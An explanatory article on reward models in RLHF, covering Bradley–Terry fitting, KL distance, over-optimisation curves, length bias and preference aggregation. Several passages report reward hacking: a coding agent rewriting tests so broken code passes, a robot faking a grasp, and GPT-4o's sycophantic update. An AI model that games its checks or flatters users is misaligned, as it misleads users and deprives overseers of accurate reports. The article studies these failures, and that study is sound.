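# Reward-model over-optimisation and the Bradley–Terry preference model

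## Reward models as stand-ins for human judgement

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on work that no program can check, such as summarising an article, explaining a diagnosis or declining a request politely. They collect human choices between pairs of responses and fit the reward model to those choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Then they adjust the language model until its responses score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

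A reward model's score is only an estimate of human judgement, which becomes a problem when a training algorithm optimises for it. At first, the responses improve as the score rises. With further optimisation, the score keeps rising while the responses stop improving and eventually get worse. Researchers call this reward-model over-optimisation.

### Why people compare instead of grading

The modern form of the method comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula, such as a backflip. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds on average. The team asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to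 compare clips consistently than to give them consistent absolute scores. On the robotics tasks, a network trained to predict comparisons also worked much better than one trained to predict the true reward totals, probably because those totals vary so much in size. On Atari, where the team had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better.

The same reasoning applies to text. Someone who scores one-sentence answers out of five must decide what a four means and keep to that meaning fifty answers later, whereas comparing two answers requires no scale. People can also judge work that they could not have produced. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, gives this as the reason for collecting preference data at all. According to Lambert, nearly everyone who trains reward models now uses pairs, reducing each judgement to one chosen and one rejected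 response.

A bare choice leaves out how much better the winner was, and it can also disagree with grades. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both from people for the same responses, turned the 1–7 grades into implied choices, and found a mismatch in 58% of 500 comparisons. That figure includes pairs with equal grades where the direct comparison still produced a winner, so it overstates how often people reversed themselves. Some of the disagreement was substantive, though. For some pairs, annotators gave the denser response the higher grade but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, who added comparisons to an existing dataset of ratings, observed that nobody had good evidence on whether comparisons make better reward models, because public datasets held one format or the other and never a matched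 set of both. Comparisons are the standard because they are easy to collect and fairly consistent.

### The pipeline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that most later work follows. They started from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had learned to predict the next word of internet text, so it was better at continuing a document than at doing what a user asked.

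The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. The resulting model at least attempts the task.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked four to nine responses, which gave six to 36 pairs to compare. To build the reward model, the team took the fine-tuned model, removed the final layer that picks words, and trained the rest to output a single number for each response, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which response a labeller would choose. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a very good reward model would often mispredict an individual choice.

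The last stage is optimisation. The language model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The 31,000 prompts for this stage carried no human labels. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so the reward model, which can score any number of responses, takes its place. An alternative, best-of-n sampling, saves training compute by leaving the language model unchanged. It draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

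Training a language model to score well on a reward model can improve its answers. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Over-optimisation occurs when the training continues past the point where it helps.

### Policy, proxy, gold and distance

The literature's terms come from reinforcement learning. The *policy*, $\pi$, is the language model being optimised, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before optimisation, which in the pipeline above means the model after supervised fine-tuning. The *proxy reward* is the score that the training algorithm increases, called a proxy because it stands in for something else.

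Human judgement is hard to measure throughout training because asking people to judge responses at every step of every run would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large, fixed reward model, whose score they call the *gold reward*. This model labels the pairs used to train a smaller proxy reward model. They can also use it at any point to measure how well the policy is doing by the standard that produced the labels.

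Researchers also need to know how far the policy has moved from where it began. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or KL distance:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the reference policy. For each response drawn from the optimised policy, we divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, measured in nats if they are natural logarithms.

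Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a short one and a long one, and the reference policy gives each with probability 0.5. After training, the policy gives the long one with probability 0.9. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

The distance would be zero if the policy had not changed, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, the maximum in this example, if it always gave the long response. Real policies choose among far more responses, so the distance can be much larger. A policy that always gives a response to which the reference policy assigned a probability of one in a thousand has moved $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats. The order of the two policies matters, since swapping them in the example gives 0.511 nats. The distance does not measure quality, since a policy that gave the *short* response with probability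 0.9 would also have moved 0.368 nats.

To limit over-optimisation, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the same log-ratio from the reward during training. This term is known as the KL penalty.

### The score climbs and quality turns down

Goodhart's law sums up the difficulty: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in the 1970s about British monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down once officials tried to use them for control. The wording quoted here came later.

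For reward models, the law shows up when proxy reward and gold reward are plotted against KL distance from the reference policy. Both rise at first, because the proxy has captured much of what the gold model rewards. Then the proxy reward keeps climbing while the gold reward flattens, peaks and falls. Gao and colleagues found this pattern with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. The fitted curves appear later, with the measurements.

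Anyone training a real product sees only part of this picture. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that agreed with users to an absurd degree, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to Lambert's summary of the company's account in *Lecture 9*, a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the main rewards, but offline benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no measure of flattery to weigh against the good results.

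The gold line measures quality only by the standard of the labelling model. Gao and colleagues state that their experiment does not cover a second gap, between labels and what people actually want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball. The people who gave the feedback were approving the wrong thing, and a reward model that matched them perfectly would have approved it too.

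Response length is the best-documented feature that raises the score. If the more informative response in a training pair tends to be both preferred and longer, a reward model can predict many of the choices from length. It will then keep giving higher scores to longer responses, even when they are far longer than any in its data. Gao and colleagues present this as a hypothetical, and add that they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

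Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward longer answers can explain. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model fitted to human preferences on long-form questions, and the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward. Few bins held answers from both before and after training, so they repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together, and the share rose to 15%. Under standard training, it was 27% for synthetic dialogue and 53% for technical questions from StackExchange. Length therefore didn't explain the whole gain in any setting, and it explained less than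 half for the StackExchange questions.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The paper warns that these judges may also be biased towards longer answers. The experiment is strong evidence that a proxy reward can rise mostly because of one surface feature, but it is not evidence that readers were worse off with answers of 230 tokens than with answers of 100.

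Other groups have also found that reward models favour longer responses. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between length and reward across 4,000 responses, scored by a reward model trained on a widely used set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), policies trained with ordinary PPO drifted towards the longest responses they could generate. A reward model can amplify a slight length bias in its preference data. The preference sets that Singhal and colleagues used leaned only slightly towards longer responses, yet on the long-form questions the correlation between length and score was 0.72. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between the responses their annotators preferred and those they rejected, though they had capped every response at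 128 tokens.

### How over-optimisation differs from overfitting and reward hacking

A model overfits when it memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones of the same kind. An overfitted reward model predicts poorly on held-out pairs, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, which overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all pairs into a single pool, their reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved the problem and raised accuracy on held-out pairs.

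A reward model that has passed that test can still be over-optimised. Held-out pairs contain responses like those in the training pairs, whereas an optimised policy produces different responses, selected because they score well. Lambert explains in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the policy really does get better at earning the proxy reward, and Lambert's slides add that it does so on validation data as well. Checking the proxy reward on new prompts will therefore not reveal over-optimisation.

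Lambert's conclusion that the fault lies in the metric and has nothing to do with generalisation holds for the policy but is too strong for the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model supplied every label, so there was no human error or disagreement, yet gold reward still fell. They attribute most of the decline to the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data. This is a failure to generalise, though over a wider range of responses than held-out pairs can test. Christiano and colleagues reported an early case with the same cause. When they trained the reward predictor only on comparisons gathered at the start of training, those comparisons captured only part of the true reward, and an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, repeating the same volley endlessly.

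Overfitting can also contribute to over-optimisation, because a policy can exploit the errors that a reward model learns by overfitting. Testing the reward model on more held-out pairs will reveal overfitting, but detecting over-optimisation requires judging the optimised policy's own responses by a standard other than the reward model.

Reward hacking is the broader term, covering any case in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted, wherever the reward came from. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) include rewards from AI judges, from programs that check mathematical answers, and from unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. A coding agent that rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes has hacked its reward, even if no reward model was involved. That survey lists over-optimisation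 among the synonyms or near relatives of reward hacking, while Gao and colleagues treat it as the special case in which the reward is a learned model. The narrower sense also keeps the link with the curve, because a policy optimised against a reward model typically improves before it deteriorates, so there is a best place to stop. An agent that goes straight to editing the tests may never pass through a stage of writing better code.

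## Fitting a reward model to pairwise comparisons

A reward model gives each response a numerical score, but labellers only choose which of two responses they prefer. To fit the model to these choices, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. They usually use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs, such as wines or sports teams. Ernst Zermelo had studied the same formula in the 1920s as a way to rate players in tournaments.

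### From strengths to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$. The probability that $i$ beats $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength, $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. As Lambert explains, it is common to work with the logarithm of the strength, $r_i = \ln p_i$. This can take any value, positive or negative, which suits the output of a neural network. The probability becomes

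$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which increases from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at $t=0$. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 means even odds, and each additional unit multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by $e \approx 2.72$.

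Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley–Terry model to video clips of an agent. Their network predicted a reward for every moment of a clip. They summed the rewards for each clip and put the two totals into the formula. They compared these totals to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A reward gap of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ gives the same odds. With language models, the whole response usually gets a single score, so no summing is needed.

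### Why the curve is logistic

Many curves rise from 0 to 1, so the choice of the logistic curve needs a justification. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a set of assumptions that leads to it. Each response to a prompt has a fixed utility $r$. An annotator, drawn at random from some population, adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the response with the higher total. Each annotator is perfectly consistent, so the randomness in the labels comes from which annotator is drawn.

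The logistic curve follows if the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Write $U_1 = r_1 + \varepsilon_1$ and $U_2 = r_2 + \varepsilon_2$ for the two totals. To find the probability that $U_1$ is larger, take each possible value $u$ of $U_1$, multiply its probability density by the probability that $U_2$ falls below $u$, and integrate:

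$$P(U_1 > U_2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(u-r_1)} \exp\!\left(-e^{-(u-r_1)}\right) \exp\!\left(-e^{-(u-r_2)}\right) du.$$

Substituting $t = e^{-u}$ turns this into a simple exponential integral:

$$P(U_1 > U_2) = \int_0^{\infty} e^{r_1} e^{-t\,(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})}\, dt = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

If the biases are $s$ times as spread out, the probability is $\sigma((r_1-r_2)/s)$. Choices alone can't distinguish large utilities with large noise from small utilities with small noise, so researchers usually absorb $s$ into the scores. The scale of the annotator noise alone therefore sets the unit of reward.

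Gaussian biases would give a slightly different curve, the one in Louis Thurstone's 1927 model. Sun and colleagues say the logistic version is preferred because it fits the data better and makes the mathematics easier. They also note that the same formula can follow from other assumptions, for instance that the annotators share one set of scores and the comparison itself is random. A good fit would therefore not confirm the explanation based on annotators' biases.

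The derivation assumes that the noise has the same spread for every response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption by giving each response a distribution of quality ratings instead of a single score. If half the annotators love an answer and half dislike it, its distribution can have two peaks. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every distribution is a Gumbel curve of the same shape.

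### The loss and its gradient

The fitting method is maximum likelihood: choose the network's parameters $\theta$ so that the labels in the data set are as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per pair. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each pair contributes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l),$$

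where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller chose and $y_l$ is the other one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences, after the standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

When several raters judge the same pair, the label can be the fraction $\mu$ who chose the first response, known as a soft label. The loss is then $-\mu \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-\mu)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the first score minus the second. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this equivalently as minimising the KL divergence between the label's probabilities and the predicted ones. This divergence is over the two outcomes for one pair and doesn't measure how far a policy has moved. Christiano and colleagues used soft labels for ties, setting $\mu = 0.5$ when a contractor called two clips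 equally good, which draws the two scores together. They discarded pairs that contractors called incomparable.

Training changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, which the gradient determines:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_w) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_l)\bigr].$$

A gradient descent step raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ scales the step and equals the probability the reward model assigned to the labeller preferring the rejected response.

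| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

A pair that the network already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly affects training, while a pair that it orders wrongly by a wide margin has nearly the maximum effect. This is efficient when the network is wrong, but it gives the same heavy weight to a labeller's mistake, such as a misclick. The loss on a mislabelled pair also keeps growing with the gap between the two rewards.

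Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. The predicted probability becomes $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$, which never drops below 5%. When a label contradicts a gap of 10, the plain loss is 10 nats and the label's weight is almost 1. With the adjustment, the loss is 3 nats and the weight is below 0.001, so the label has almost no effect on training. The loss functions OpenAI later used for summaries and for InstructGPT, the instruction-following model of Ouyang and colleagues, omit this adjustment.

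### Three responses, two sets of comparisons

Suppose people compare responses A and B 100 times and choose A 75 times. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that A wins. The 75 choices of A pull the gap up with weight $1-p$ each, the 25 choices of B pull it down with weight $p$ each, and the two forces balance when

$$75(1-p) = 25p, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 0.75 \quad\text{and}\quad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10.$$

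At the best fit, the predicted frequency equals the observed one. Now suppose that people also choose B over a third response, C, in 75 of 100 comparisons. That gap is $\ln 3$ as well. If B's score is 0, A scores 1.10 and C scores −1.10. Nobody has compared A with C, but the model has a prediction:

$$P(A \succ C) = \sigma(2\ln 3) = \frac{9}{9+1} = 0.90.$$

If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model multiplies the two odds of three to one and predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. Because the model can infer results that were never observed, a modest number of comparisons can rank a large number of items. These inferences depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Thurstone's Gaussian version, fitted to the same data, predicts 91%, which no realistic experiment on preferences could distinguish from 90%. The two versions differ much more when the odds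 are far from even. If A beat B and B beat C 99% of the time each, the logistic curve would have C beating A about once in 9,800 comparisons, and the Gaussian curve about once in 600,000.

The prediction can also be false. If people chose A over C only 75 times in 100, no three scores would reproduce all three frequencies, and the best fit would be a compromise of 68% for each neighbouring pair and 82% for A against C. The next section covers whether real preferences break the pattern in this way.

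### A scalar head on a language model

In the example, each response has its own score, estimated from about 200 comparisons. Public leaderboards rate chatbots in a similar way. Sun and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Preference data sets for reward models typically have only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, because each response is compared only once. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ of them. Even with enough comparisons, separate scores would be useless for training a policy, because the policy produces new responses that nobody has compared with anything.

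Sports analysts face the same difficulty when a new team enters a league, and statisticians had an answer by the 1970s: compute the score from features of the item, such as a team's line-up or its budget. Items with similar features then share evidence. A reward model does this with the features that a language model has already learned. In the notation of linear algebra,

$$r_\theta(x, y) = w^\top h_\theta(x, y) + b,$$

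where $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the list of numbers that the network holds in its last layer after reading the prompt and response, and $w$ and $b$ form a small added layer, the scalar head, that turns the list into one number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from a model that they had trained to summarise Reddit posts and gave it a head with random initial weights. The usual practice, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, is to read the score at the last token, normally a special marker for the end of the text, and to discard the outputs at all earlier positions. These models read from left to right, so only the last position has the whole response behind it.

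Because the responses share one network, a single comparison changes the scores of many responses at once. Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted probabilities still approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true reward is a smooth enough function of a fixed set of features and training gets close to the lowest possible loss. The guaranteed rate slows sharply as the number of features grows, and large language models have thousands, so developers can't use the theorem to decide how many comparisons to collect. The theorem also covers only the average error over the kind of pairs in the data. The network has to extrapolate scores for other kinds of responses, so some later methods score unfamiliar responses pessimistically.

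*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports reward models ranging from 350 million to about 70 billion parameters, with the larger ones generally doing better on new data. Ouyang and colleagues nonetheless used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out pairs, but its training was less stable and it greatly increased the compute needed for the later optimisation. Mostly for historical reasons, they initialised the final 6-billion-parameter model from a GPT-3 model tuned on public question-answering and reasoning data sets. Starting from plain GPT-3 or from the model fine-tuned on demonstrations gave similar results.

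### Collecting and batching the comparisons

What a reward model learns depends on which pairs people compare. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baselines and the posts' authors. Ouyang and colleagues collected most of their responses from supervised models and some from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. Zhao notes that if every rejected response is plainly bad, the reward model learns coarse distinctions such as format but not subtle ones such as accuracy, while pairs that are too close produce noisy and expensive labels.

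The instructions given to labellers also matter. An earlier OpenAI project produced summaries that its labellers rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training labellers in detail, answering their questions in a shared chat room and tracking how often they agreed with the researchers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model was therefore fitted to a somewhat different standard from the one used in that evaluation.

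In the InstructGPT interface, a labeller first graded each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked them all. The instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but the team dropped tied pairs before training, which discarded useful information. Christiano and colleagues observed that ties are quite informative for the reward model as long as they are not too common. In the loss above, a tie is the only kind of single label that pulls two scores together.

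Ranking produces many pairs with little labelling effort, but the pairs are not independent. A labeller who ranks A above B and B above C cannot put C above A. The likelihood treats the three outcomes as independent and so overstates the evidence. The overlap also explains why the reward model of Ouyang and colleagues overfitted when they shuffled the pairs. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so a single pass through the data could use it in eight separate updates. Keeping a prompt's pairs together also saves computation, since the network needs to process each of the nine responses only once to score every pair. Each update covered 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

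The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's training labellers is typical. The rate was 77.3% for a separate group who had not taken the screening test and had produced no training data. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so careless contractors can't be the only cause of disagreement.

The agreement rate between labellers isn't enough to determine how much a reward model could improve, because the same rate is compatible with different limits on accuracy. Suppose each labeller independently prefers the more popular response in a pair with probability $m$. Two labellers then agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. If every pair were equally hard, 73% agreement would mean $m \approx 0.84$, a reward gap of about 1.65, and a perfect reward model would match 84% of individual labels. If instead 46%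 of pairs had an obvious winner and 54% were coin flips, agreement would still be 73%, but a perfect reward model would match only 73% of labels. Every other mixture with the same agreement rate gives a limit between these two.

### An arbitrary constant for every prompt

Comparisons leave part of the score undetermined, however many of them there are. Take any reward model $r(x,y)$ and add to it an amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Zhao gives the one-line proof that nothing observable changes:

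$$\bigl[r(x,y_w) + c(x)\bigr] - \bigl[r(x,y_l) + c(x)\bigr] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

Suppose two answers to a medical question score 4 and 2, and two poems written for another prompt score 1 and −3. Adding 10 to both poem scores, making them 11 and 7, would fit the comparison data equally well. The scores therefore don't show that the better medical answer is better than the better poem, or that anything above 3 is good enough to show a user. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* names the missing acceptance threshold as a main weakness of ordinary reward models. A trained network's offset for each prompt comes from its starting weights and what it learned from other prompts. The constant $b$ in the scalar head cancels out of every gap, so its gradient from the loss is zero.

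Comparing responses to different prompts would fix the offsets relative to one another, leaving a single undetermined constant for the whole data set. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting such comparisons and see no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt. The mathematics supports this, but it is less clear what an annotator means by preferring a poem to a diagnosis. If the label mixes the quality of a response with the appeal of its topic, the relative offsets would be wrong.

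The offsets are mostly harmless for optimisation. Best-of-n chooses among responses to one prompt, so adding the same amount to all their rewards doesn't change which one it selects. In reinforcement learning, every policy's average reward on a prompt shifts by the same $c(x)$, so the best policy stays the same. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on the offsets cancelling to apply the Bradley–Terry loss without a separate reward model.

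To make the scores easier to interpret, researchers recentre them by subtracting a constant so that a familiar set of responses averages zero. Stiennon and colleagues used the human-written reference summaries for this, and Ouyang and colleagues used the labellers' demonstrations. Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average score to zero for every reward model, so their curves of proxy and gold reward start from the same point. Subtracting one number can't remove the differences in offset between prompts. Those cancel only when two policies answer the same prompts, so if responses average a reward of 2 on one set of prompts and 1 on another, we can't tell which responses are better.

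### Separable labels and the size of the scores

In the A, B, C example, the 25 choices of B over A keep the gap at $\ln 3$. If people had chosen A all 100 times, a larger gap would always have made the data more probable, so no finite gap would be best. Similarly, if some network ranks every pair in a data set as labelled, scaling up all its scores always reduces the loss on every pair. Statisticians call such data separable. The likelihood then has no maximum at any finite scores, and people's preferences no longer determine the size of the scores, which depends on the learning rate, the amount of training and any penalty on large weights.

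Noisy human labels should prevent this, but a large network can often separate them too. Each pair usually appears only once, so a second label seldom contradicts the first, and the network can fit mistakes and matters of taste. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for more than one pass quickly raised the loss on held-out pairs. Inflated scores would contribute to that rise, because a confident wrong prediction adds a loss, in nats, roughly equal to the gap between the two scores. Ouyang and colleagues stopped after one pass, whereas Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

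A different loss can set the scale directly, and *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports trials of several. With a hinge loss, a pair stops affecting training once its gap reaches a chosen margin $m$. Another variant divides the gap by a temperature $T$ before applying the logistic function. This doesn't fix the scale on its own, because a network can multiply all its scores by $T$ and recover the original fit, but it may change the course of training.

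How much the scale matters depends on how the scores are used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would do. This is correct for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the policy trades reward against distance from the reference policy. In that setting, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty, and stretching some gaps more than others changes which responses the policy favours.

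Gao and colleagues had to address the problem because their labels contained no noise. For each of 100,000 pairs, they marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the difference. They had also tried sampling labels from the gold model's probabilities, but the results were noisier. When the gold gap is $\ln 3$, the better response would be preferred in three-quarters of human-like labels, but it is preferred in all of theirs. A proxy trained on their labels therefore makes predictions with far too much confidence.

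Their remedy was to recalibrate each proxy after training. They set aside validation pairs with soft labels, which keep the gold model's degree of confidence, and rescaled the proxy's outputs to fit them. Written out, with $\mu$ for the soft label, this means finding the factor $k$ that minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu \log \sigma(k\Delta) + (1-\mu)\log \sigma(-k\Delta)\bigr].$$

If the proxy had a gap of 4.4 on the pair above, it would predict the better response with 99% confidence. Multiplying the gap by 0.25 reduces it to 1.1 and the confidence to 75%, which matches the gold model. The same factor applies to every pair, so it corrects the typical level of confidence but not errors on individual pairs.

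Gao and colleagues applied the recentring and rescaling only after the experiments had finished. Neither operation would have affected best-of-n, since both preserve the order of the responses. They expected little or no effect on reinforcement learning, because they mostly trained without a KL penalty and their training algorithm adjusts its step size to the scale of the loss. Recalibration makes the proxy and gold curves comparable on one plot, but it does not correct the proxy's ranking errors.

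## Testing the Bradley–Terry assumptions and the fitted model

Real preferences can break the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, such as that each response has a single score, and the fitting procedure will still produce scores without warning. Developers therefore have to check the assumptions against the data and then check the fitted reward model separately.

### Preferences that go in circles

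Suppose that people compare responses A, B and C, with equal numbers of comparisons per pair, and that they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A in two-thirds of the comparisons for each pair. Each response then wins half of its comparisons. At the best Bradley–Terry fit, each response's predicted wins equal its observed wins, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Predictions from a table of the three frequencies would be right 67% of the time. Predictions from the best possible ranking would be right only 56% of the time, because any ranking gets at least one of the three pairs backwards.

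The failure is easy to detect if people judge the same pairs repeatedly. With 90 comparisons per pair, the 60 observed wins are more than three standard errors above the predicted 45. But most pairs in preference data sets for language models are labelled only once, so these data sets can't show a cycle directly.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning, that human preferences do form cycles, because people judge different comparisons on different attributes. A reader might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity and C over A for brevity. Raheja and Pochhi do not estimate how often this happens with language model responses.

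Pooled data can contain a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, their pooled choices produce the cycle above.

### Annotators who want different things

Disagreement among annotators can distort the scores even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority then prefers A to each of the other two. But if each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, with scores of 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

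| Comparison | Observed frequency | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |

B comes first because it has the most wins in total. It wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, whereas A averages 60%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this is a general result. With unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. In the example, A averages 1.2 points per voter, B 1.4 and C 0.4. The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. If $p(a,b)$ is the observed frequency with which people choose $a$ over $b$, then for every response $a$

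$$\sum_b p(a,b) = \sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b).$$

The left side is the Borda count, up to a constant, and the right side increases with $r_a$, so a higher count always goes with a higher score. The theorem assumes the model can give every response any score, which a network with shared features cannot always do.

The result also depends on which pairs people see. If nobody had compared B with C, the fit would have put A first and tied the other two. When the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold, changing the mix of pairs leaves the scores the same apart from sampling error, so refitting on a different mix is a practical way to test them.

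B is arguably a good choice, since it is everyone's first or second preference, while A is the last choice of 40%. But Borda count can override a minority with a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the benefit to 80% of users by one unit each and raises it for the other 20% by twenty units each. Mentioning it then raises the average benefit by 3.2 units, but only 20% of users' choices favour the answer that does so.

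Income in this example is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, a variable that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. The Borda count order does match the order of average benefit if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% in the earlier example claimed to rank the responses A, C, B, then A would average 1.2 points, B 0.8 and C 1.0, so A would come first.

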